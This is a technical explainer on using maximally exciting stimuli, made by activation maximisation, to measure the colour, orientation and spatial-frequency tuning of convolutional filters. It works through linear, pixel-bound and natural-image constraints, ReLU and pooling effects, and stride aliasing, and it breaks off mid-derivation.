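# Maximally exciting stimuli as a way to measure the colour, orientation and spatial-frequency tuning of convolutional filters

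## What is a filter's tuning, and what is a maximally exciting stimulus?

A convolutional neural network is a computer model that processes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer holds a set of filters, small grids of numbers, learned in training, that respond strongly to some local patterns and weakly to others. A filter's tuning describes the patterns it responds to strongly, such as red rather than green, or narrow vertical stripes rather than broad horizontal ones. A maximally exciting stimulus (MES) is an artificial image that a computer adjusts, step by step, until one chosen filter responds as strongly as possible. Researchers then measure the colour, orientation and fineness of the pattern in that image and attribute the results to the filter. They do this mainly for layers deep inside a network, where a filter's own numbers don't form a meaningful picture when displayed.

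### Filters, units and receptive fields

Much of the work on tuning uses AlexNet, the network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) presented in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, or a variant of it. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters. Each is 11 pixels high, 11 wide and 3 deep, with one set of weights for red, one for green and one for blue. To compute a response, the network multiplies each of the 363 pixel values in a patch of the image by the corresponding weight, sums the products to get a dot product, and adds a constant called the bias. The network then moves the filter four pixels along, a step size called the stride, and repeats the calculation row by row until it has covered the image. Each filter produces a 55-by-55 response map from a 227-by-227-pixel image.

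A *filter* is a set of weights, and a *unit* is that filter applied at one position, with a single number as its response. The 3,025 units of a first-layer AlexNet filter share the same weights and differ only in position, so we can describe the tuning of the filter as a whole.

A filter can have positive and negative weights arranged in slanted stripes, with two full cycles across its 11 × 11 pixels. Its input might be a patch of light and dark grey stripes in the same pattern, with mid-grey counted as zero, so that light pixels are positive and dark ones negative. When the stripes line up with the weights, every product of a pixel and its weight is positive, and the sum is large. When the stripes are shifted by half a cycle, the light stripes fall on negative weights and the dark stripes on positive ones, so the sum is just as large but negative. AlexNet follows each convolution with a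 ReLU, which sets negative responses to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the next layer receives a strong signal for the first alignment and nothing for the second.

AlexNet also applies pooling after some of its layers, which keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood of the map. A slight shift of the stripes then matters less, because a neighbouring unit responds to them and the maximum changes little.

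Stride and pooling also widen a unit's receptive field, the region of the image that can affect it. A first-layer unit in AlexNet covers 11 × 11 pixels, and neighbouring units are 4 pixels apart. A pooling window three units wide therefore spans 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels. The window moves two units at a time, so neighbouring pooled values are 8 pixels apart. A second-layer filter is five pooled values wide, so it spans 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 pixels. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) give the general rule in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. Each layer contributes its filter width minus one, multiplied by all the earlier strides, and the receptive field is the sum of these contributions plus one. For AlexNet's five convolutional layers, this gives 11, 51, 99, 131 and 163 pixels.

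These figures are upper limits. Pixels near the centre of a receptive field reach the unit by more paths than pixels at the edge, so they influence it more. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that this influence follows a bell-shaped curve and that the region with a real effect fills only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field.

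### Tuning, from one striped patch

An experimenter can vary several properties of the striped patch one at a time. To measure orientation tuning, the experimenter rotates the patch in small steps through 180 degrees, after which the stripes look the same again, and records the response at each step. The plot of response against angle is an orientation tuning curve. The curve peaks at the filter's *preference*, here its preferred orientation. The filter's *selectivity* is how far the response drops on either side of the peak. Two filters may have the same preferred orientation even though one stops responding ten degrees away and the other's response barely changes.

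Tuning curves are often bell-shaped, but they don't have to be. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) compares neurons in a high-level visual area of the brain with AlexNet units, using rotated objects instead of stripes. Several units in AlexNet's third-last layer had fairly narrow curves with two peaks, perhaps because the training images included mirror-flipped copies. A single preferred angle does not fully describe the tuning of such a unit.

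Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles in a given length, counted at right angles to the stripes. The example patch has 2 cycles per filter width, or about 0.18 cycles per pixel. The same stripes continued across an image 224 pixels wide would make about 41 cycles per image, so a frequency means little without its unit. The finest pattern a pixel grid can show alternates light and dark pixels, at half a cycle per pixel. A uniform patch, with no stripes, has a frequency of zero.

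A tuning curve isolates one property only if the others stay fixed or average out. For example, a filter that responds only to slanting stripes will ignore vertical ones of any width, so vertical stripes can't reveal its spatial-frequency tuning. To avoid this problem, *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (2018) measured frequency tuning with concentric rings, which contain every orientation equally.

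A filter is colour selective if its response depends on differences between the red, green and blue values. If its weights are the same in all three sheets, it responds only to light and dark. Hue is measured in degrees around the colour wheel. In *Acquisition of similar properties by filters in the same stream* (2025), the neuroscientist Hiroshi Tamura reports one filter with a preferred hue of 22 degrees, which is orange, and another at 179 degrees, which is cyan. A patch of yellow and blue stripes has an orientation, a frequency and a colour contrast, and some filters are selective for such combinations.

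Any image is a sum of regular stripe patterns of many frequencies and orientations, which the two-dimensional Fourier transform recovers. The last term, the *amplitude spectrum*, refers to the strength of each pattern. For the striped patch, it has a pair of peaks whose distance from the centre gives the frequency and whose direction gives the orientation. The amplitude spectrum omits *phase*, the position of the light stripes. Two filters can therefore have nearly the same orientation and frequency but respond in nearly opposite ways to any particular image, as two near-vertical filters from Tamura's 2025 network do. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, their amplitude spectra were 0.002 apart, but a pixel-by-pixel comparison of their weights gave 0.843, because the light stripes of one nearly coincided with the dark stripes of the other.

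### Weights that make a picture, and weights that do not

In the first layer, these properties can be seen by displaying the filter's weights, without an artificial image. The weights have the same layout as a patch of a colour photograph, so they only need rescaling to the usual range of pixel values. Some of AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters look like grey stripes at various angles, and others like soft blobs of colour. *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams* (Tamura, 2024) measured such pictures in a two-stream variant of AlexNet. One filter was red, with almost no orientation selectivity and a preferred spatial frequency of zero. Another was colourless, with an oblique orientation and a preferred frequency of 2 cycles per filter, much like the striped patch above.

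VGG11, a network from 2014, has first-layer filters only 3 pixels wide, and Tamura did not try to quantify orientation or frequency from so few weights.

From the second layer on, a filter's weights have no natural display as a colour image, because they apply to the previous layer's response maps instead of to pixels. A second-layer filter has a separate sheet of weights for each first-layer map it receives. In the original AlexNet, which divided its channels between two processors, each second-layer filter has 48 sheets of 5 by 5 weights. Three sheets can be shown as red, green and blue, but there is no natural way to assign colours to 48. A single weight means something like "add a little of first-layer filter 17's response two steps to the left".

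One way to picture a second-layer filter is to add up pictures of the first-layer filters in proportion to their second-layer weights, but this leaves out the ReLU and the pooling, which can change the answer completely. Honglak Lee and colleagues used this method in 2008 and obtained what looked like corner detectors. *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fu, 2023) shows the problem with an example from AlexNet's second layer. Fu traced a light square on a dark ground and its negative through two first-layer filters with opposite contrast preferences. The second-layer output was nearly the same for both images, because the ReLU had removed the negative responses before the two maps were combined. Adding the pictures of two such filters would tend to cancel them into grey, even though the second-layer filter responds to edges of either contrast.

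### The stimulus and its names

The MES fills this gap by treating everything between the image and the filter as a single function that takes in pixels and returns one response, so nobody has to interpret the weights in between. An optimiser usually starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the response, changes the pixels to increase it, and repeats. The result is a colour image, even for a filter five layers deep, so it can be described directly in terms of hue, orientation and spatial frequency.

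A stimulus can be optimised for a single unit or for a whole filter. A stimulus for a single unit can only have structure inside that unit's receptive field. For a filter, the optimiser usually raises the average over the response map, so the pattern tends to repeat across the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, call these the neuron and channel objectives, and used the channel objective for most of their images. Tamura also maximised the mean over all of a filter's units.

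The maximally exciting stimulus (MES) has no standard name. Researchers usually call the procedure that produces it *activation maximisation*. Tamura calls the image a "most effective stimulus", also abbreviated MES, and Zhu and Cangelosi call it an "activation maximization signal" in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025). Neuroscientists tend to write "optimal stimulus" or "most exciting input". Machine-learning researchers mostly write "feature visualisation", after the article by Olah and colleagues.

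Two of the names can mislead. "Feature visualisation" has sometimes included attribution, a different family of methods that mark which part of a given photograph caused a response. "Preferred stimulus" sometimes means only the first-layer weights displayed as images, as in *Local Unsupervised Learning for Image Analysis* (2019), where no optimiser is used.

### From cats to gradient ascent

Physiologists were characterising cells by the stimulus that excites them most long before convolutional networks existed. In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel projected bars and edges onto a screen in front of anaesthetised cats while recording from single neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision. In 1959 they reported neurons that fired strongly for a bar at one angle and weakly at others. They searched by hand, so they could find only shapes they had thought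 to show. Later physiologists, including Movshon and De Valois, used striped gratings to measure spatial-frequency selectivity in the same area.

With an artificial network, a researcher can compute the direction in which to change the stimulus instead of guessing it. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, turned this into a general method and coined the name activation maximisation. They wrote the task as an optimisation problem:

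x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here x is the image, h(x) is the response of the chosen unit, and x* is the image that makes the response largest. The condition fixes the overall strength of the image at ρ, because otherwise the optimiser could often raise the response by increasing the contrast. For a first-layer unit, the solution is proportional to the filter itself, so the method agrees with direct inspection in the only layer where both are possible.

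Erhan and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of network, one trained on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and the other on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. They ran the optimiser from nine random starting images. For units in the third layer, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, although they had expected many different ones because the response is a complicated function of the pixels. They also fed each unit's best pattern to the other units and found that it mostly drove the unit it came from. Both results were encouraging, but they are weak evidence about a network like AlexNet because they came from small networks without convolutional layers and from tiny grey images. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the approach to convolutional image classifiers to generate a picture of each object class.

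There are two other ways to measure a deep filter's tuning, neither of which uses an optimiser. An experimenter can show the filter a large set of test patterns, such as gratings, which gives complete tuning curves but only for the properties that vary across the set. The experimenter can also search a photo collection for the images that excite the filter most. These stimuli are realistic, but it remains unclear what in each photograph caused the response.

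## Why should the strongest stimulus reveal what a filter is tuned to?

Showing a filter a set of gratings gives many points on its tuning curve, whereas an MES gives only the peak. We can usually infer little about the rest of a function from the location of its highest point. A filter that only multiplies and adds is an exception, because the image that excites it most is a copy of its weights, and the weights determine its response to every other image. Deeper units resemble such a filter only partly, to a degree that depends on the constraint on the image and on the nonlinear steps between the image and the unit.

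### The exact case

A linear unit computes r = w · x + b. Here x is the list of pixel values in the patch, measured from mid-grey, w is the list of weights and b is the bias. We can picture x and w as arrows in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The L2 norm, written ‖x‖, is the length of the arrow, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If θ is the angle between the two arrows, then w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ. A cosine is never larger than 1, so

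w · x ≤ ‖w‖ ‖x‖

This is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The two sides are equal only when x points in the same direction as w. If we fix the length of x at ρ, the best image is therefore

x* = ρ w / ‖w‖

and the MES is the filter itself, at a different contrast. With two pixels and weights of 3 and 4, for example, the best image of length 1 is (0.6, 0.8), which gives a response of 5 before the bias. The image (1, 0) gives 3. The bias shifts every response equally, so it has no effect on which image wins. A ReLU after the sum has no effect either, as long as the largest response is positive.

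In this case the amplitude spectrum of the MES gives the filter's complete tuning for orientation and spatial frequency, including the width of each curve. This is because a linear unit's response to a grating, shifted to its best position, is proportional to the filter's amplitude at that grating's orientation and spatial frequency. The MES does not give the bias or the overall scale of the weights.

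The network in *Local Unsupervised Learning for Image Analysis* builds in the length constraint by rescaling each patch to length 1. Its filters also have length 1, so the dot product is cos θ. It reaches 1 when the patch matches the filter exactly, which is possible only if the filter has no negative weights, because the network's pixel intensities are never negative. Most networks don't rescale their patches, so the researcher has to limit the image's length another way. *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields* (2020) subtracts a penalty that grows with the image's length, because the goal is to find a direction in image space. For a linear unit, subtracting λ‖x‖² gives a best image of w/(2λ), which is a scaled copy of the filter.

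### Limits on each pixel

A screen limits each pixel separately, not the length of the whole image. Suppose that no pixel value may differ from mid-grey by more than c. Each pixel adds its own product to the sum, whatever the other pixels do, so the best choice is to push every pixel to its limit, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative:

x* = c sign(w)

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) uses this formula to explain why changes too small to see can mislead an image classifier. If n weights have an average magnitude of m, the response rises by cmn, so thousands of small weights can together have a large effect. In an MES, the same arithmetic gives a pixel with a tiny weight as much contrast as a pixel with a large one.

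Colour illustrates the difference. For example, a filter might respond to a uniform patch with weights of 1.0 for red, 0.2 for green and −0.1 for blue. On the colour wheel, red is at 0 degrees and yellow is at 60. When red is the largest value and blue the smallest, the hue in degrees is 60 × (green − blue) / (red − blue). Adding mid-grey to all three values does not change the hue.

With the L2 constraint, the image is proportional to the weights, and its hue is 60 × 0.3 / 1.1, or about 16 degrees, a reddish orange. With the pixel bound, red and green go to their maximum and blue to its minimum, which gives a pure yellow at 60 degrees. The yellow is the stronger stimulus on a screen. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, with mid-grey at 0.5, the yellow produces a response of 0.65. The orange, with its contrast raised until red reaches its maximum, produces 0.525.

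When each colour channel is bounded, the optimal uniform patch can only be black, white or one of six hues spaced 60 degrees apart. If the green weight fell from 0.01 to −0.01, the filter would barely change, but the hue of its MES would jump from yellow to red. The exact hue is therefore a poor measure of the filter's colour tuning, although it usually shows which colour channels have positive weights and which have negative.

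Both constraints are cases of a limit on the image's Lp norm, which is the sum of the p-th powers of the pixel magnitudes, raised to the power 1/p. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) gives the general solution. Each pixel of the best image has the same sign as its weight w and a magnitude proportional to |w|^(1/(p − 1)). At p = 2 the exponent is 1, so the best image is proportional to the filter. As p grows without limit, the exponent falls to 0 and all the magnitudes become equal, as with the pixel bound. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and only the largest weight matters, so the example filter's colour would be pure red, at 0 degrees.

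The pixel bound preserves orientation and spatial frequency better than hue. Smooth stripes become hard-edged ones with the same angle and spacing. The hard edges add weaker components at higher multiples of the original frequency, such as three and five times, but the main peak stays in place. The extent of the pattern changes more, because stripes that fade towards the edge of the filter's patch appear at full contrast all the way out in the bounded image. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the analysis and interpretation of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields*, describe a similar difference between two constraints in physiology. At a fixed L2 norm, a larger grating has to be fainter, whereas at a fixed contrast an experimenter can extend the grating indefinitely.

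The pixel bound also removes the guarantee that the image determines the filter. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), a critique of feature visualisation, proves this with images of two pixels, each between 0 and 1. One unit has weights of 1 and −0.1 and a bias of 0.1, and another has weights of 0.1 and −1 and a bias of 1. Both give their largest response, 1.1, when the first pixel is white and the second black, and their smallest, 0, for the reverse. But when both pixels are white, the first unit's response is 1.0 and the second's is 0.1. The best image, the worst image and both response values are therefore not enough to tell the two units apart.

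### A preference for natural images

Many researchers also steer the optimiser away from images that look nothing like photographs. The simplest mathematical way to do this uses the covariance matrix C of natural images, which records how strongly each pair of pixel values varies together across a set of photographs. For an image x, the quantity x'C⁻¹x is small for patterns that are common in photographs and large for rare ones, such as fine checkerboards. Fixing this quantity limits how much of each pattern the image can contain.

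We can find the best image by changing coordinates. Let x = C^½u, where C^½ is the matrix that gives C when multiplied by itself. The constraint then fixes the ordinary length of u, and the response is (C^½w) · u plus the bias. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the best u is proportional to C^½w, so

x* ∝ Cw

If the statistics of photographs are the same at every position, C multiplies the amplitude of each grating separately by that grating's average power in photographs. This power falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the spatial frequency. The table shows this rule applied to a filter whose amplitude is largest at 3 cycles.

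| Frequency (cycles per filter) | Filter amplitude, and MES under the L2 constraint | Natural power (1/f²) | MES under the natural-image constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.000 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.063 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.008 |

The peak moves from 3 cycles to 1, although the filter is the same. A milder constraint that multiplied the amplitudes by 1/f would put the peak at 2. Each peak is correct for its constraint, so a reported frequency can't be interpreted without knowing which constraint was used. Blurring the image during optimisation has a similar effect because, as *Feature Visualization* points out, it amounts to an L2 penalty that depends on frequency.

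If pixel values are measured from their mean, the vector Cw is also exactly the average of many natural patches, each multiplied by the linear part of the filter's response to it. This kind of MES therefore describes the filter and its usual inputs together. Dividing each of its amplitudes by the power of natural images at that frequency gives the filter alone, provided that the unit is linear and the optimiser has reached the true maximum.

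Orientation is safer here, because at any one frequency photographs have fairly similar power in all directions. Colour is only partly safe, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel in a photograph tend to rise and fall together. Suppose they have equal variances and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. The example colour weights of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.1 then become 1.09, 1.01 and 0.98. The hue is still 16 degrees, but the image is almost neutral, so a measure of colour selectivity would be far too low. If the correlations were unequal, the hue would change too.

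### What carries over to deeper units

A ReLU network is linear within small regions of image space. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the network only multiplies and adds, so a deep unit's response to an image x is w(x) · x + b(x), as Roth and colleagues describe for ReLU classifiers. The effective weights w(x) depend on which ReLUs are on.

A limited version of the first-layer result holds for deep units. Suppose the optimiser has found a maximum at a fixed L2 norm, and the image x* is not exactly on the border between two regions. If the effective weights w(x*) pointed in a different direction from the image, turning the image slightly towards them would increase the response without changing the image's norm. No such turn exists at a maximum, so the image must be proportional to w(x*). The MES of a deep unit therefore shows the effective weights for that one image. It doesn't show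 the different effective weights that the unit applies to images that activate other ReLUs.

The pattern that most excites a filter can also depend on the total contrast allowed. For a linear filter, raising this limit makes the best image stronger but doesn't change its pattern. *Non-linear Convolution Filters for CNN-based Learning* (2017) compared linear filters with filters that also multiply pairs of pixels, and found that the best pattern for the non-linear filters changed with the total contrast.

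Raising the contrast can turn a unit's preferred orientation by 90 degrees. Suppose the unit's response is 2v + h², where v and h are the contrasts of vertical and horizontal stripes in the image, and the total contrast is fixed at ρ, so that v² + h² = ρ². Up to ρ = 1, the best image has only vertical stripes. Beyond that, v stays at 1 and all the additional contrast goes into h. At ρ = 3, the horizontal stripes are almost three times as strong as the vertical ones.

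Berkes and Wiskott found the same pattern in general for units with linear and squared terms. The linear part determines the best image at low contrast and the squared part determines it at high contrast. They usually set the image's length to the average length of the unit's normal inputs, which is also sensible for deep filters. In a network with ReLUs and no biases, the best pattern would be the same at every contrast, because doubling the contrast of any image would double every response. AlexNet has biases, so the length of the image can affect its readouts.

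### Edges of either contrast

The square on a contrasting background that Fu traced through AlexNet shows what a ReLU can do in a single step. The second-layer filter is number 132, and the two first-layer filters are numbers 5 and 47. Treat those two as exact opposites, and let s be the first filter's response at an edge, so that the second filter's response is −s. Without ReLUs, the sum of the two would always be zero. With them, the sum is

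max(s, 0) + max(−s, 0) = |s|

For the light square, let s be +1 at the left edge and −1 at the right edge. The ReLUs pass the first filter's response at the left edge and the second filter's at the right. For the dark square, s has the opposite sign at both edges, so the ReLUs pass the second filter's response at the left edge and the first filter's at the right. The sum is 1 at each edge for both squares. AlexNet also pools the first-layer maps before the second layer combines them. According to Fu, the second-layer weights were not essential to the match between the two squares, but they did make the filter sensitive to which side of the edge the square was on.

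For a unit that computes |s|, the two best images of a fixed length are w and its photographic negative. An optimiser returns one of them, depending on its random starting image. Both have the same orientation and spatial frequency, but they differ in contrast polarity (which side of the edge is light), so the polarity of the returned image is arbitrary. If the unit gives slightly more weight to one polarity, every successful run may return that polarity. This looks like a strong preference even if the other polarity produces 95% of the response.

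Hue has the same problem. For the weights of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.1, the negative image has a hue of about 196 degrees, a blue close to cyan. A unit that combined this colour filter with its opposite would respond equally to the orange and the blue. The MES would correctly identify the line between the two colours on the colour wheel, but its choice of one colour over the other would be arbitrary.

### A ring of best phases

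Neuroscientists know a stronger form of this effect from complex cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to stripes at a particular angle but hardly depend on where the light stripes fall. Hansard and Horaud (2020), in *A Differential Model of the Complex Cell*, describe the energy model that Adelson and Bergen proposed for these cells in 1985. It uses two filters, p and q, with the same orientation and frequency but with stripes a quarter of a cycle apart:

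r = (p · x)² + (q · x)²

If the image contains matching stripes with phase φ, the filter responses are A cos φ and A sin φ, where A depends on the contrast. The sum of their squares is A², whatever the phase. Rotating the stripes or changing their spacing reduces A and therefore the response. The unit thus has one best orientation and one best frequency, but it responds equally to every phase. Each run of the optimiser can stop at a different phase, and averaging many of the resulting images would give a nearly grey image.

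ReLUs can approximate the ring without squaring. If four filters have stripes a quarter-cycle apart, the sum of their ReLU outputs is proportional to |cos φ| + |sin φ|, whose minimum over phase is 71% of its maximum. With eight evenly spaced filters, the minimum rises to 92% of the maximum. Training rarely produces perfectly even spacing or weights, so a real unit will usually respond slightly more strongly to one phase than to the others.

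Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, point out that this small imperfection hides the unit's invariance to phase. With a perfect ring, different random starts can reveal many phases. Their imperfect model of a complex cell responds at over 80% of its maximum to every phase but peaks at one, so the optimiser can return the same kind of striped patch for it as for a unit that responds only to that phase.

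Orientation and frequency are preserved through these steps because the combined filters share them, which the architecture does not guarantee. Hansard and Horaud criticise the general scheme of pooling simple filters because it sets no limits on the filters' positions, orientations or frequencies. Suppose a unit pools one filter for vertical stripes and one for horizontal stripes. If it adds their responses after a ReLU, its MES is a plaid with both orientations. If it takes the larger response, its MES has only one of them and doesn't show that the unit also responds to the other. Reporting a single preferred orientation would be misleading in both cases.

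### One unit or the whole filter

The derivation for linear units applies to one position in the response map, but researchers often obtain a filter's MES by maximising its average response over all positions. If a first-layer filter moves one pixel at a time, and we ignore the edges of the image, the filter applies every weight to every pixel once. The average response before the ReLU therefore depends only on the average red, green and blue values of the image. Stripes add nothing to this average because their positive and negative responses cancel, so the image that maximises it is a uniform colour.

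Applying a ReLU before averaging solves this. A response that swings smoothly between +1 and −1 averages zero, but after a ReLU it averages about 0.32, so the optimiser can raise the score by adding stripes of the right orientation and frequency. It still can't find a preferred phase, because moving the whole pattern sideways moves the response map without changing its average. Cadena and colleagues optimised single units for this reason. The average over a whole map is insensitive to shifts by construction, so an image optimised for it can't show whether an individual unit is also insensitive to them.

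### The width of the peak

For a linear unit, the MES gives the whole filter, and therefore the width of each tuning curve. It no longer gives those widths if the unit's output goes through an unknown nonlinear function, even if the MES itself stays the same. For example, the units in *Local Unsupervised Learning for Image Analysis* raise their rectified response to a power, which is 40 in one network. If slightly rotated stripes give a dot product of 0.9, compared with 1 for a perfect match, a plain ReLU unit would respond at 90% of its maximum, while a unit with the same weights and a power of 40 would respond at about 1.5%. The second unit is much more narrowly tuned, although both have the same MES.

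*Don't trust your eyes* proves a more general result for functions made of straight-line pieces, the kind that ReLU networks compute. In the worst case, predicting a unit's responses from its most and least effective images, and its response values for them, is no better than always guessing the middle of the response range. If the least effective image is gradually changed into the most effective one, one unit might stay at its minimum for the first half of the change and then climb to its maximum, while another might reach its maximum by halfway and stay there. Both units have the same most and least effective images and the same responses to them, but at the midpoint one is at its minimum and the other at its maximum, so no rule that uses only this information can predict both correctly.

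This is a worst-case result, and the paper doesn't establish how often training produces such misleading units. Still, it shows that the peak alone isn't enough to determine a tuning width. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) makes the same point about experiments on the frog's eye, where many different models can share one best stimulus but differ in everything else. Its remedy is to start from the best stimulus, change one property at a time and record how the response falls.

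## How is the stimulus generated, and how do the choices shape it?

To generate an MES, a researcher holds a trained network's weights fixed and changes one image to maximise a chosen response. This procedure, activation maximisation, uses the same calculus as training but adjusts the image instead of the weights. Some choices that look like technical details can set the spatial frequency or colour of the result almost regardless of the filter.

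### The algorithm

```
choose the response h(x) to maximise
for each random seed:
    x = starting image
    repeat for a fixed number of steps:
        y = x after a small random shift or rotation    (optional)
        J = h(y) − λ × penalty(x)                       (penalty optional)
        g = gradient of J with respect to x
        x = x + η × g
        rescale or clip x to meet the constraint
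    save x and h(x)
compare the saved images
```

The forward pass, the network's normal calculation from image to response, computes J. The backward pass applies the chain rule from the response back to the image and gives the gradient g, which has one entry for each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour image. An entry of 0.3 means that a tiny increase in the corresponding image value would raise J by 0.3 times that increase. The learning rate η sets how much the image changes at each step.

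The two-pixel unit with weights of 3 and 4 illustrates the loop. Its gradient is always (3, 4). Suppose the image starts at (1, 0), the learning rate is 0.1, and we rescale the image to length 1 after every step. The first step gives (1.3, 0.4), which rescales to (0.96, 0.29). The response rises from 3 to 4.04, then to 4.56 and 4.80 over the next two steps, and approaches its maximum of 5 as the image approaches (0.6, 0.8).

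In *MEIcoder*, Sobotka, Baroni and Antolík (2025) trained a convolutional network to predict the responses of neurons in the mouse visual cortex, then used it to generate a maximally exciting stimulus for each of more than 7,000 neurons. Each image started as noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.15. After every optimisation step, they restored that mean and standard deviation and clipped any pixel value beyond ±1. Because the mean is zero, fixing the standard deviation also fixes the L2 norm, at about 7.2 for a 36-by-64-pixel image. Generating all the images took 55 minutes on one graphics processor.

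The rule for updating the image can override the L2 constraint. Many recipes use Adam, an optimiser that divides each value's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. For a linear unit the gradient never changes, so the division leaves only its sign, and every pixel moves by the same amount. The image then approaches the solution under a pixel bound, even if the researcher rescales it to a fixed L2 norm after every step. The colour filter with weights of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.1 would yield yellow, at a hue of 60 degrees, instead of the correct orange, at 16 degrees. Including the L2 limit in J as a penalty avoids this, because the gradient then falls to zero at the correct image.

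The optimisation loop rarely has a natural stopping point. Zhu and Cangelosi treat the stopping rule as a free choice, like the learning rate, and use 1,000 steps throughout. In *Feature Visualization*, the optimisation still seemed to make progress as the number of steps grew exponentially, so 2,560 steps did not reach a maximum.

### One unit or the whole map

If h is the response of one central unit, pixels outside its receptive field have a gradient of exactly zero, so without a penalty they never change. The pattern can cover at most 51 × 51 pixels for a second-layer AlexNet unit, about 5% of a 224 × 224 image, and at most 53% of the image for a fifth-layer unit.

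Maximising a filter's average activation over its whole map gives nearly every pixel a gradient, and the same pattern tends to appear wherever the filter has a unit. Neighbouring copies share pixels because the units' receptive fields overlap. In AlexNet's fifth layer, units are 16 pixels apart but have receptive fields 163 pixels wide, so two neighbours overlap across 90% of their width. The image that maximises the average is a compromise between the images that would best excite each unit, and the spacing of its pattern need not match that in the best image for any single unit.

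The average also needs a nonlinearity to produce a pattern at all. At stride 1, every weight of a linear filter meets every pixel, apart from those near the edges, so only the average colour of the image counts:

mean response = b + R̄ Σw_R + Ḡ Σw_G + B̄ Σw_B

where R̄, Ḡ and B̄ are the average red, green and blue values of the image. Pattern can enter only through a nonlinear step, such as the filter's own ReLU. For a deeper filter, the ReLUs and pooling in earlier layers are enough, even if the researcher averages the response before the last ReLU.

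A single-unit stimulus can show the pattern's phase and size, but it should be measured only within the unit's receptive field. A filter-mean stimulus fills the image and so suits a whole-image amplitude spectrum, although that spectrum reflects the spacing between copies of the pattern as well as the pattern itself.

### Patterns set by the stride

When the stride is greater than one, each weight is applied to only some of the pixels. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 2-by-2 filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1 that moves two pixels at a time. The gradient of its summed response is −1 at one pixel in every four and 1 at the others, in a regular grid. Gradient ascent would add this grid to the image, although the filter contains no repeating pattern.

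AlexNet's first layer, with 11-by-11 filters and a stride of 4, produces a 4-by-4 version of the same grid. Each pixel is multiplied only by weights from every fourth row and column of the filter, so its gradient is a sum of four, six or nine of the 121 weights. The linear average depends on 16 pixel averages per colour instead of one. The grid repeats every four pixels, or 56 times across a 224-pixel image.

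A ReLU increases the advantage of patterns that look the same at every step of the filter. If vertical stripes repeat every four pixels, each step lands on an identical patch, so every unit gives the same response. At the best alignment this response is a positive value, A, and the average is also A. Stripes of most other widths reach different units at different phases, so with the same peak response their average after a ReLU is only about 0.32A. The optimiser will therefore produce the four-pixel period instead of the filter's preferred period if the filter responds at least a third as strongly to it.

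This condition is easy to meet. The example filter has 2 cycles across 11 pixels, and the four-pixel period has 2.75 cycles across the same width. If the filter's stripes fade smoothly to nothing at the edges, its amplitude at that frequency is still about 69% of its peak. A filter-mean stimulus could then give a preferred frequency of 56 cycles per image instead of the correct 41.

Signal-processing engineers call this confusion of frequencies aliasing. Leterme, Polisano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps*, show that max pooling after AlexNet's first layer can reduce the effect of aliasing on the responses, but only for filters with suitable frequencies and orientations. Pooling also has its own stride, so second-layer units are 8 pixels apart and units in layers three to five are 16 apart, and the corresponding periods are 28 and 14 cycles per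 image. In one of Tamura's networks, the median preferred frequency of the deeper filters in the less colourful stream was 14 to 15 cycles per image. The agreement with 14 may be a coincidence, particularly as the second-layer filters, whose period is 28, gave a similar value, but it is worth testing with shifted images.

ResNet34 and ResNet50 contain filters one pixel wide with a stride of two, which use only a quarter of their input positions. *Model Stitching and Visualization* (2023) points out that only those positions receive a gradient through such a filter, which leaves noise in the rest. Max pooling has a similar effect because it passes the gradient only to the largest value in each window. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) found that high-frequency power jumped at each max-pooling step and was much lower when average pooling replaced max pooling.

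Shifting the image randomly before each step counteracts the regular grid. Over all 16 possible alignments with AlexNet's stride, each pixel is multiplied by each weight equally often, so the linear part of the gradient becomes uniform again.

### Two kinds of noise

Even with a suitable learning rate, unconstrained ascent on the pixels tends to produce an image full of fine texture that looks meaningless. Strides and pooling explain part of this. Zhu and Cangelosi also point to networks' sensitivity to small, high-frequency changes, which also makes adversarial examples possible. The texture does excite the filter, so whether it counts as an artefact depends on what the image is for. It is a correct answer to which image of a given contrast produces the largest response, but a poor guide to which visible pattern the filter detects in photographs.

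Leftover noise from the starting image is different because it has nothing to do with the filter. For a linear unit without a penalty or rescaling, the image after T steps is

x = x₀ + Tηw

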